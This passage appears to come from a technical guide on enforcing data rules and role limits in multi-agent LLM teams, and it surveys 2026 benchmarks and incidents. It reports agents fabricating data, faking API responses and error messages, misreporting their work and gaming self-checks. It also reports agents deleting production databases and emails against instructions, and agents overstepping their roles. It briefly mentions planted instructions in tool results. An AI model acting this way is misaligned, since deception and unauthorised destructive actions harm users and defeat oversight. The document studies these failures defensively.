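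The first rule also partly makes up for a weakness in the fourth. If the model produces a later Q3 figure from its training data, there is no file to check against the cutoff. But the figure is not in the table either, so the first check will probably find it.

### The right number in the wrong row

Suppose the note reads "Q2 revenue was 120 (row Q1)". The number is in the table, its digits are exact and the row label is correct for that number. The sentence is still false, because Q2 revenue was 126. If the accompanying list has the correct Q2 value, a program that checks only the list would approve the note.

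*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this kind of error. In one question, an agent had to find how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held. The agent answered 256, which it had copied correctly from a filing, but that was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. *NumTrace* calls this a "right number, wrong account" error, and such errors made up most of the failing claims of all three agents tested.

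Their scoring program runs three separate checks on each number. The value check compares its digits and arithmetic with the source. The binding check tests whether the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the sentence claims. The support check tests whether the cited source is authoritative and supports both the number and its meaning. The answer of 256 passes the first check and fails the other two. In the revenue note, 120 passes the value check but fails the binding check because the period is wrong.

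Code can check binding here only because someone has already recorded what each number in the source means. Zhu and colleagues wrote 216 rules that affect the reference answers, 194 of which were their own design choices. After they fixed 18 kinds of fault in the scorer, the share of Claude Opus 5.5's claims that passed the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the model's answers had not changed. A developer who writes such a check should therefore read some of its rejections before blaming the agent.

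For a four-row table the mapping is simple, and the developer can avoid most of the problem by having the program print each quarter beside its value, so that the analyst writes only the commentary. But "revenue rose every quarter" contains no number and still makes a claim about Q3 that the table cannot support. "Revenue for the year was 387 (Q1 + Q2 + Q4)" cites the cells it uses and adds them correctly, but presents three quarters as a year.

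A model can judge sentences like these if the question is narrow. *Sapien* (2026), a system that enforces policies on agents, lets a rule ask a model a yes-or-no question and gives the model only the texts it needs to answer. For the revenue note, the question could be whether a sentence states or implies anything about Q3. The answer can still be wrong, or result from an instruction planted in the text. In *Sapien*, however, the answer can only add to the restrictions that code already enforces, so a wrong answer cannot permit anything the code forbids.

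### How one research group turned incidents into rules

The Alfred Wegener Institute, a German centre for polar and marine research, developed some of its data rules from failures. Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that the group built between 2023 and 2026. The systems analyse climate models, answer questions about local climate, assess climate risks and search a data archive.

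In the best-known kind of fabrication in the catalogue, a download failed and agents in two of the systems carried on by filling variables with random numbers and giving those variables names that suggested climate-model output. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group's climate-analysis system now checks for this pattern. Before any code runs, a program inspects its structure and blocks it if a variable with a name such as `awi_tos`, which denotes sea-surface temperature from one particular model, takes its values from a random-number generator.

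That rule describes something a program can observe, unlike "do not fabricate data". It also still allows legitimate uses of random numbers, such as statistical resampling. However, it is narrow and would presumably miss the same fabrication in a variable called `x`.

Other incidents involved substitute data that looked real. Early versions of the climate-risk system presented synthetic climate averages and invented lookup tables with high confidence, and attributed them to real datasets that had not produced them. The group banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that cannot reach its real source must now return an explicit, low-confidence failure that names what is missing. *CMIP-Forge* applies a similar rule. When its search of the climate archive returns an error, the agent receives an unambiguous failure signal, and the program stops it from continuing with made-up dataset details.

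Tools need to report failures explicitly because an empty result is ambiguous. In one session, a broken search component reported "no relevant documents found", and the system answered without the literature it was supposed to consult. In another, a search for natural hazards returned nothing for a coastal city prone to storm surges, because the source covered the area poorly. The resulting text, "no disasters recorded for this location", could easily reassure a reader. A tool should return different messages for "the search found no matches", "the source does not cover this place" and "the search failed".

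Some breaches are harder to notice because the answer is reasonable. One system's answer put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coast, which was roughly right, but the supplied data contained no such distance. In another study, an agent replaced three high-resolution climate models with lower-resolution versions without reporting it, although it had footnoted smaller substitutions. Comparing the requested and delivered identifiers would have listed all the changes, whereas a rule to "mention important changes" would have let the agent decide which ones to report.

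The group compares every DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in the references with the sources the agent retrieved. It introduced this check after finding that 7 of the 21 DOIs in one literature review had never appeared in the agent's search results.

The catalogue is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but the group warns against using it to estimate how often they happen. Record-keeping was uneven, and nobody measured how many incidents each new rule prevented. The catalogue is most useful for its method of asking, after each incident, which record would have exposed the problem before the answer went out.

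### When no honest answer satisfies every rule

A set of rules can be impossible to follow even when each rule is checkable. Suppose the developer adds a sixth rule to the revenue team, requiring every note to state the year's total. With Q3 missing, the analyst can obey it only by inventing a figure or presenting a partial sum as the total.

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026), a study from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, examines what an agent does in such a position. It starts from an incident with a GPT-4o banking agent that had to receive a one-time password before giving out billing data. When a user wrote that the connection would die unless it provided the information, the agent replied with a made-up Python error message that included a memory address. It produced two more of these messages, then resumed normal service when the user offered a password.

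Researchers use the term "constraint-evasive fabrication" for cases where no response can satisfy all the active rules, so the agent invents an outside obstacle and reports it as fact. To study it, they built a banking agent and a program that blocked the step the customer wanted, such as viewing a bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer, and its prompt did not mention system errors or timeouts.

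The experiment had nine levels of pressure, numbered 0 to 8. Levels 1 to 3 added threats and hints but left the agent's honest replies available. From level 4 to level 7, the prompt barred the agent, one step at a time, from sharing billing data, dropping its persona, citing bank policy and retracting an earlier claim. At level 8, the customer also challenged the agent's story with contrary evidence.

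They found no fabrication in 420 turns at levels 0 to 4. They then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each, half at level 5 and half at level 7, and found fabrication in six. It affected 14 of 240 turns at level 5 and 71 of 240 at level 7. The agent blamed an "audit restriction" and a slow hand-off to a billing module, though its prompt mentioned only a loading screen. At level 7, the prompt contained fragments of error messages, and the agent completed one as "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout".

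In six further trials, the agent received the customer's real balance in its context partway through the conversation. It used the balance when it had not yet fabricated anything and hedged after one fabricated turn. In the other four trials, after two or more fabricated turns, it ignored the correct balance. Each condition had a single trial, so this pattern needs replication.

The results come from one old model, and newer ones may behave differently. The paper's description of the behaviour as spontaneous is too strong, because the level 2 prompt permitted "plausible explanations", the level 3 prompt hinted at fabrication, and each level added to the earlier ones. The number of fabrications counted also depends on the definition, since the paper describes the agent citing non-existent audit restrictions at level 4 but records no fabrication there. The study is therefore better evidence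 that impossible rules can produce false excuses than of how often they will.

### A permitted way to stop

Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that before each response, the program should check that the agent can follow all its active rules at once, and otherwise pass the case to a person or use a safe default, but they have not tested this. With only a few rules, a developer can do much the same by hand. For each awkward input, such as an empty table, two conflicting values for Q2 or an unreachable database, the developer tries to write an answer that breaks no rule. If that is impossible, the rules need a fallback. The sixth rule could become: "State the year's total if all four quarters have values. Otherwise write 'total unavailable' and name the missing quarters."

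Several of these systems already treat such an answer as correct. NumTrace gives credit for "not reported" when a company has disclosed nothing, FinVerify can abstain, and Kuznetsov and colleagues say that "unknown" must be an allowed answer.

The option to report that data is unavailable also needs an observable condition, or an agent can use it to avoid the work. In the banking study, agents invented timeouts to report that a source was unavailable. The analyst should be able to report an unreachable source only if the trace contains a failed call to it, and a missing value only if the cell is empty. Rodríguez and colleagues propose a similar comparison, which would flag an agent that reports a billing timeout when the program has logged a successful response.

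The other agents also have to accept a note that reports missing data. If the reviewer is instructed to reject any note without a yearly total, it will send that note back to the analyst, who will find the same empty cell and face the same pressure to fill it.

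## How often agents break data rules stated only in the prompt

A developer can write a checkable rule and a fallback for missing data but state both only in the prompt, where nothing enforces them. How often an agent breaks the rule depends on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Measurements from 2026 range from almost no violations to violations in nearly every run.

Part of that range comes from what the studies count. An agent that fills an empty cell with an estimate when nobody told it not to shows a tendency to complete tasks, and the problem may go away once the developer writes a rule against it. If the prompt already prohibited estimates, the agent disobeyed, and the written rule was not enough. Disobedience here includes breaking a rule by mistake.

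### An empty file and a missing interface

In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) built 33 research tasks that no agent could honestly complete and ran seven models on each. The agents could run code, read and write files, and call a `quit` tool if a task was unsolvable. The researchers checked the reports and traces by hand and found explicit misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%). The figure rises to 34.2% if it includes reports that were flawed but did not amount to misconduct.

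Three of the tasks did not include the data the agent needed. In one, the agent had to compare vibration readings from industrial machines, but the file contained only a header row. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule.

No rule explicitly prohibited this. The closest was a request in the task description to keep conclusions in line with what the data supported. But the system prompt forbade "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty", and the description of the `quit` tool equated quitting with project failure. These runs therefore measure how agents tend to behave under pressure to continue.

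To isolate the effect of the pressure, Yang, Liu and Xu ran the three missing-data tasks with and without those lines in the system prompt, three times per model. Each model therefore had nine runs in each condition:

| Model | With pressure: runs with synthetic data | Of these, undisclosed | Without pressure: runs with synthetic data | Of these, undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
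| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM 5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi 2.5 Pro | 6 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| All | 36 of 63 | 13 | 35 of 63 | 2 |

Without the pressure, the models made up data about as often but admitted it far more often. GPT-5.2 made up no data in 18 runs, although the paper's summary attributes the behaviour to all seven models. The main results do record one case of misconduct by GPT-5.2 on these tasks.

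For the revenue team, a disclosed estimate is better than a hidden one, but it still breaks the rule to report a missing value as missing. The experiment cannot show how much that rule would have helped, because neither version of the prompt included it. The results do give developers a reason to look for prompt lines that discourage agents from stopping. CrewAI's default "my job depends on it!" is a milder example, but *SciIntegrity-Bench* did not test anything like it.

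Other tasks in the set did state a rule. In one, the agent had to analyse interview excerpts using only Anthropic's API and one named Claude model, and save the full response, but it had no API key. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake response, with a message identifier and usage statistics, and delivered its analysis as if the call had succeeded. Two similar tasks required Google's API and a fixed set of genomics tools. Across the three tasks, the annotators found problems in 20 of 21 runs and explicit misconduct in 7. Gemini, Qwen and Kimi accounted for two cases each and GLM for one, while Claude, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek had none.

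The agent disobeyed, but it had no way to follow all its instructions. The task required an interface that it could not reach, and the system prompt forbade giving up, much as in the banking experiment on constraint-evasive fabrication. The rate of 20 in 21 is therefore weak evidence of how often agents disobey in ordinary work. The experiment also had only three tasks of each kind, and the researchers labelled the results themselves without measuring how well their labels agreed.

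### Papers written under stated rules of conduct

Agents also break stated rules when they could do the work honestly. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own published or forthcoming papers. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, running the experiments and writing them up. The task specification required, among other things, that the numbers in the paper trace to entries in the logs. The agents had no time limit, and the program relaunched them up to five times if they judged their own work incomplete.

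A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with its code and logs. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every item on the integrity checklist:

| Agent | Submissions passing every integrity item (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Submissions with numbers that contradict the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 |
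| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 |

A single discrepancy fails a paper, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training when the log shows 320. Each submission faced about 18 integrity items, so an agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each item would pass all 18 only 15% of the time.

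The table also gives the best available comparison of successive models, because they all did the same work under the same rules. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 65.3% of the items and Opus 5.5 passed 90.4%, although Opus 5, released between them, did worse than both. OpenAI's models rose from 88.7% to 97.8%. The best current agents follow most stated rules of conduct in long research tasks, but even GPT-6 Astra broke at least one rule in 4 of its 15 papers.

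The most common failures were a paper that did not match its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had never done (68). In 23 submissions, the agent used held-out test data during development, which breaks a common data rule. Only two submissions presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

Asking an agent to verify its own compliance did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues read the traces of 64 runs and found that in 58, the agent had accepted weak evidence that it had met a requirement. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but omitted four from its launch script. It then built a completeness check from the script instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete.

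### Real numbers from the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 papers from the same submissions and found that most numbers contradicting the records were misplaced rather than invented. It searched the agents' own result files for the source of 256 numbers, 45 of which were not reported results. Of the other 211, 158 could be traced, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 had no source. Weighted to represent all the numerical claims in those papers, misplaced numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

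In one case, an agent reported the standard deviation from a different experiment as its method's error. In another, it presented the result of a single run as the average of three. A third paper gave a cost multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a timing line that read 1.57 seconds. Even the six numbers without a source may not be invented, because an agent can calculate a value and fail to save it.

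The rule "do not invent figures" does not cover a real figure used in the wrong place. A rule that requires the agent to name the file, run and metric behind each number comes closer to covering this error. The error can also pass an automated check, since a program that looked for each number anywhere in the agent's files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported ones.

The figure of 21 passes partly depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same checklist, and it passed 12 where GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so the ranking is better supported than the pass rate and is less likely to result from GPT-6 Astra favouring its own company's models.

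Zhu and colleagues found the same kind of error in financial work, where they could separate it from copying mistakes. NumTrace asks 540 questions about 2,163 company documents. The table sets the results of its value check beside those of its binding check, which tests what each number refers to:

| Agent | Claims that pass the value check | Claims that pass the binding check | Right number for the wrong thing, as a share of all claims | As a share of failing claims |
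|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

DeepSeek has the lowest share in the last column because it also made more errors of other kinds, and it gave the right number for the wrong thing more than twice as often as the other two. The column's definition is broad enough to include correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. The shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54% if we exclude cases that failed only because a correctly calculated result differed from the reference answer.

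Whether these errors count as disobedience depends on the rule. The prompt required the agents to work only from the documents provided and to quote the exact line behind each number. The harness partly enforced the limit on sources, since the agents had no web access. The prompt included no instructions for deciding what a number refers to, because the test was meant to measure that skill.

The hardest questions asked for the combined holding of an investment group, which depends on official instructions about which firms to include. Only 42% to 49% of claims on these questions passed the binding check. In half of the wrong-thing errors, the agent gave one firm's holding as the whole group's. The agents had not been given the rule about which firms to include, and the study did not test whether adding it to the prompt would help.

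Some of the agents also lacked the evidence they needed. In a separate test, the search step found every necessary passage for only 57% of questions. An agent that lacks evidence should say that it cannot answer. Claude declined to give 17.4% of the requested values, GPT 17.8%, and DeepSeek only 3.3%.

The error analysis by Guan and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with NumTrace, found a similar pattern. Of 190 wrong answers from financial agents, 145 had missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and only 2 had a problem with arithmetic or accounting consistency. The analysis sorted errors by cause regardless of what the agents' instructions said about sources, so it shows a tendency toward evidence errors but doesn't measure how often agents break a stated rule. A single model call classified each answer, and no person checked the labels.

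### More rules, longer conversations and conflicting instructions

General tests of instruction-following include every rule in the prompt, so they measure compliance directly. Most of their rules concern form, such as a required word or a maximum length, because code can check those easily.

Models follow a smaller share of rules as the number of rules grows. In IFScale, a 2025 test, models had to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored the reports from 24 model configurations. With 10 required words, every configuration included at least 92% of them. With 500, the best configuration included 69% and the worst included 7%.

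Few data teams have 500 rules, but compliance problems start with far fewer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that compliance became less predictable at 7 to 15 constraints and dropped for nearly all models beyond 15. A prompt with five data rules, a page of formatting instructions and the framework's default text could easily exceed 15 constraints.

The chance of at least one breach grows with the number of rules, just as it does with the number of calls. If a model follows each of ten rules 92% of the time and breaches are independent, it follows all ten in only 43% of answers. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of such tests, reports that once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from each model broke at least one, whatever the format of the list.

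These figures also depend on how compliance is measured. Kutomanov cites a 2025 experiment with ten simultaneous rules in which the success rate was 65.7% when judged by a model but 21.3% when checked by code. A developer who relies on a model to judge compliance may therefore overestimate it.

Models also follow rules less reliably in long conversations. In SEQUOR, a 2026 test that Kutomanov describes, compliance fell over 50 turns by more than 11% for a single rule and by more than 38% for several rules at once. In an older test with up to 20 turns, repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. In a CrewAI team, where each task starts with a new message, the developer can do this by restating the data rules in every task description.

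However, a long run is not necessarily worse than a short one. In the research-paper study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, longer runs had lower integrity scores because the weaker agents ran for longer. The association disappeared once the analysis accounted for which agent did the work and on which task.

Models also break prompt rules when other instructions contradict them. *IH-Benchmark*, by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on more than 2,300 conflicts between instructions. When a user's request contradicted a rule in the system prompt, the models followed the rule 84.6% of the time on average. When the contradicting instruction was planted in the result of a tool call, they resisted it 69.6% of the time. Overall scores varied widely by model configuration, from 32.9% to 97.8%.

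The lower figure is more relevant to a data team, whose agents spend much of their time reading files. Several models also resisted planted instructions to take an unauthorised action better than planted instructions to change the facts or language of the answer. Following a comment in the revenue file that reads "estimate any blanks" would change only a number, so the comment belongs to the second, more dangerous group.

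Rates from general tests don't transfer directly to data rules. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that the finished text doesn't show whether a model followed an instruction about process, such as reading each file individually. A model may therefore score well on word-count instructions and still skip half the files. Many data rules also govern process, so the research-paper study is better evidence for them because its judge could compare the paper with the code and logs.

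### When an agent deletes the data

For most rules, a low breach rate may be tolerable because someone can correct the note later. But if an agent breaks a ban on changing the source data even once, the change may be permanent.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) describes two incidents. In April 2026, a company founder said that his coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus, had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The Live Science report that Lambert cites quotes the agent in its headline: "I violated every principle I was given". Two months earlier, an OpenClaw agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk and continued after she told it to stop.

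In both cases, the agent had instructions that should have prevented the damage. Single incidents don't show how often this happens, and the agent's confession is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because it is more text from the same model. They do show that both agents had permission to delete. A written rule that an agent follows in 99.9% of calls is good enough for controlling the tone of a report, but it is poor protection for a database that the agent can erase in one call.

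### Why prompts are still worth writing

Prompt-only rules still have two advantages despite these failure rates. The first is that a developer can add or remove a sentence in a minute, without writing code, and small changes can have large effects. For example, deleting the lines that forbade stopping cut undisclosed fabrication from 13 runs in 63 to 2. But each added rule leaves less of the model's attention for the others, so it makes sense to start by deleting instructions that no longer serve a purpose.

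The second advantage of a prompt is that it can include semantic rules that code cannot check, such as the ban on exaggerating the growth. Even Lambert, who argues that code must control every write operation, recommends using prompts to guide style and design.

In NumTrace, Zhu and colleagues needed 216 rules to check what each number referred to. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra got this right in about 94% of their claims with a few lines of general instructions. For a company that publishes one revenue note a quarter, a sentence in the analyst's prompt and a person who reads the note would do the same job with much less work.

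## How often agents step outside roles stated only in the prompt

A role's limits, such as the rule that the revenue team's reviewer may not edit the note, can also exist only in the prompt. Published figures for breaches of such limits range from 1.5% to 81%, and much of the difference comes from what researchers counted and how they counted it.

### What counts as an overstep

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, count an agent as overstepping its role when it does something assigned to another agent in that other agent's role prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt for a code reviewer in ChatDev, the team of agents modelled on a software company, asked only for its most important comment and suggested revisions. The reviewer supplied both, then continued with "Here is an updated version of the code" and wrote the program itself.

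Telling the programmer to add a function would have been within the agent's role. Similarly, the revenue reviewer may write that the Q3 figure is not in the table and that the yearly total must be removed, but it may not return a version of the note with the total removed.

This test depends on how clearly the prompts divide the work. If two role descriptions overlap, an agent can overstep while following its own prompt. If no role includes a job, such as looking for the missing Q3 figure, any agent can do it without overstepping.

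The slowest way researchers detect oversteps is by having people read the traces. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had six experts examine 150 traces that averaged more than 15,000 lines each, which took each expert over 20 hours.

A model can read the outputs instead. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the role definitions, the name of the current role and the agent's output, and asked it to label the output "overstepping" or "adherent". The prompt told it to ignore the quality of the work and not to react to isolated words such as "code". The researchers then labelled a sample of 100 outputs without seeing GPT-4o's answers. Their labels matched GPT-4o's in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role. This agreement is good, but the sample came from one team built on one model.

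If a role prohibits one specific action, a program can count breaches directly, as the TeamBench benchmark does by counting edits made by reviewers. A program can also measure how closely an agent's output resembles each role description.

### The role clarity matrix

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, turn this resemblance into a number. Take the revenue team's analyst and reviewer, and suppose the reviewer has rewritten the note. The calculation has five steps:

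1. A language model converts each role description and each agent's output into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. The program compares every output with every role description using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. For each agent, a function called softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. It divides each similarity *s* by a constant τ, the temperature, and makes each share proportional to exp(*s*/τ). A low temperature exaggerates small differences.
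4. The program subtracts the ideal result, in which each agent has a share of 1 for its own role and 0 for every other role. What remains is the role clarity matrix.
5. It squares all the entries of the matrix, adds them up and takes the square root. This gives the team's total deviation *d*, and the role clarity score is 1/(1 + *d*).

With made-up similarities and a temperature of 0.1, the numbers are:

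| | Analyst's role | Reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's output: similarity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Analyst's output: share | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Analyst's output: deviation from ideal | −0.119 | 0.119 |
| Reviewer's output: similarity | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Reviewer's output: share | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Reviewer's output: deviation from ideal | 0.622 | −0.622 |

The reviewer's output resembles the analyst's role more than its own, so the reviewer's row contributes most of the deviation. The total is *d* = √(0.119² + 0.119² + 0.622² + 0.622²) ≈ 0.90, and the score is 1/1.90 ≈ 0.53. If the reviewer had only reviewed, with similarities of 0.60 to the analyst's role and 0.80 to its own, the score would be 0.81.

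The score means little on its own. At a temperature of 1, the well-behaved team would also score 0.53, so scores are comparable only if the temperature and embedding model are the same. The name is also ambiguous, because Yang and colleagues use "role clarity score" for the similarity between an agent's output and its own role description.

A bigger problem is that the score can fail to register a large change in behaviour. Zhou and colleagues trained two ChatDev agents, the chief executive (CEO) and the chief product officer (CPO), on examples in which both had kept to their roles. They did this with and without adding role clarity to the training objective. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the results were:

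| Training | Tasks with an overstep | Role clarity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Examples only | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Examples and role clarity | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Training on examples alone eliminated the oversteps but barely changed the score. The score rose only when the training rewarded it, after the oversteps were already gone. The score may have risen because the model being trained also produced the embeddings of the agents' outputs, so the model could raise the score by changing how it represented a text instead of what it wrote. The matrix may be useful for training, but comparing the two versions of the note is a better way to check whether the reviewer edited it.

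### The low figure: 1.5% of failures

The 1.5% comes from Cemri and colleagues, who developed MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams. They derived its 14 kinds of failure from the 150 traces, rather than starting with a list of expected faults, and sorted them into three groups: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate verification. One kind is disobeying the role specification, which they define as failing to keep to a role's responsibilities and constraints, so that an agent may behave like another.

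Three annotators tested the definitions by labelling traces independently, discussing their disagreements and revising the wording. Their final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 traces, which came from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and AG2, a continuation of AutoGen. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77.

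Disobeying a role was one of the rarest failures. Missing or incorrect verification accounted for 17.3% of failures, repeating steps needlessly for 15.7%, acting inconsistently with the agent's own reasoning for 13.2%, and disobeying the task's requirements for 11.8%.

The 1.5% for disobeying a role must be a share of all the failures found, not of runs, because the percentages for the 14 types of failure add up to 100. The share of runs in which an agent left its role is higher if a typical run contains several failures. At three failures per run, for example, it would be about 4.5%. It can be at most 21%, because the labelling program marks each type of failure at most once per trace.

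o1 also had to distinguish this label from 13 others. Cemri and colleagues classify a ChatDev CPO's ending a discussion without the CEO's agreement as disobeying a role, but it could also fit the separate label for premature termination. The high overall agreement does not show how reliably o1 chose between two such labels.

### The high figures: 25% to 81% of tasks

Yang and colleagues asked a narrower question and got much higher figures. They ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 1,200 short descriptions of software to build, and used GPT-4o to check each task for oversteps. GPT-4o found at least one in 42.67% of tasks for ChatDev with Qwen2.5 7B, and in 25.33% for MetaGPT with Llama 3.1 8B. Because both the framework and the model differed, these figures don't show that MetaGPT has the better design.

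Nearly all the oversteps came from a few roles. On 2,000 other programming tasks with Qwen2.5 7B, the rates were:

| ChatDev role | Tasks with an overstep | MetaGPT role | Tasks with an overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 35.7% | Product manager | 19.2% |
| CPO | 31.9% | Project manager | 15.7% |
| Code reviewer | 18.5% | Quality engineer | 2.1% |
| Programmer | 1.4% | Architect | 0.9% |
| Chief technology officer | 1.2% | Engineer | 0.6% |
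| Test engineer | 0.7% | | |

The agents that overstepped most were mainly those that plan or judge work that another agent has to produce. A reviewer that has just described a fix can easily go on to make it, whereas a programmer told to write code has little reason to do anything else. If the revenue team follows the same pattern, its reviewer needs closer monitoring than its analyst.

Zhou and colleagues tested the same framework with the same Qwen model and tasks from the same set, and found oversteps in 81.33% of them. Instead of using a model as judge, they inferred whether the CEO and CPO had kept to their roles from a marker that ChatDev agents must print when they reach a decision. On another set of tasks, the rate was 46.4% when only correctly formatted markers counted and 67.0% when badly formatted ones counted too. The marker is easy to check, but it doesn't separate disobeying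 the role from disobeying the formatting instructions.

### Why the figures differ

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Detected by | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Failures labelled as disobeying a role | All failures found in 1,642 runs | o1, choosing among 14 labels | Mostly GPT-4 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plus two open models |
| 25.33% | Tasks with at least one overstep | 1,200 MetaGPT tasks | GPT-4o, yes or no | Llama 3.1 8B |
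| 42.67% | Tasks with at least one overstep | 1,200 ChatDev tasks | GPT-4o, yes or no | Qwen2.5 7B |
| 81.33% | Tasks with at least one overstep | ChatDev tasks from the same set | A marker in the output | Qwen2.5 7B |

The denominator explains part of the gap, but even the 21% upper limit for MAST is below the lowest of the other figures. The kind of team explains some of the rest. More than a third of the MAST traces come from AG2 agents answering mostly mathematical questions, and these agents may have fewer of each other's jobs to take over than agents in a simulated company with a CEO and a programmer.

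The measured rate also depends on what the judge is asked. A model searching a trace of thousands of lines for any of 14 problems will probably miss oversteps that it would notice if asked about each agent in turn. So neither 1.5% nor 42.67% is the natural rate of overstepping.

Model size also has an effect, though a smaller one than the other differences might suggest. In ChatDev, Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 35.8% with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, compared with 55.9% for a much smaller model. This decline gives some reason to expect lower rates from today's far stronger models. But we can't estimate how low from a few small 2024 models, because today's are trained with much more emphasis on following instructions.

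### What a stronger prompt achieves

Yang and colleagues also compared four ways to reduce overstepping, applying each only to the roles that overstepped often:

| Method | ChatDev tasks with an overstep | MetaGPT tasks with an overstep | ChatDev running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.67% | 25.33% | 341 seconds |
| Boundary instruction and examples | 25.92% | 18.75% | 294 seconds |
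| Judging and regenerating | 15.25% | 15.33% | 461 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 19.33% | 228 seconds |
| Steering internal activations | 7.75% | 7.83% | 211 seconds |

**Boundary instruction and examples.** The researchers added text at the end of each role prompt asking the agent not to overstep its role, with two examples from other tasks, one of an agent keeping to its role and one of an agent leaving it. This cut the rate of overstepping by 39% in ChatDev and 26% in MetaGPT. The longer prompt did not slow the team down, and ChatDev used 15% fewer tokens overall, presumably because agents did less of each other's work.

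This method is the easiest of the four to copy. The revenue reviewer's prompt could include "REJECT: the table has no Q3 figure" as a good example and "Here is the corrected note" as a bad one. But agents using these small models still overstepped their roles in a quarter of ChatDev tasks.

GPT-4o judged whether each response from the selected roles overstepped the agent's role. If it did, the agent received its response with a short explanation of the breach and tried again. This made ChatDev 35% slower and increased its token use by 36%. A CrewAI developer can build something similar with a guardrail that has a model judge the output.

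The resulting 15.25% may be too favourable. The judges that triggered the retries and scored the results used the same model and criteria, so a type of overstep they tended to miss would go undetected both times. Even so, some agents repeated a breach or committed a new one immediately after receiving an explanation of the first.

**Fine-tuning** changes the model itself. The researchers collected 800 examples of good behaviour for each role and trained the model on them using LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. For Qwen2.5 7B, this required 45.3 GB of memory and a separate training run for each role. Fine-tuning worked well in ChatDev, but in MetaGPT it did slightly worse than the two added examples.

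**Steering internal activations.** Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next as the network processes text. The researchers ran the model on the same tasks with and without a role prompt and recorded the activations at one layer. The average difference is a steering vector **v**, the direction in which the role prompt shifts the activations. They also trained a simple detector to estimate the probability *p* that the agent is overstepping, based on the activations.

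While the agent writes, the program changes the activations **h** at that layer before every token:

**h**′ = **h** + α*p***v**

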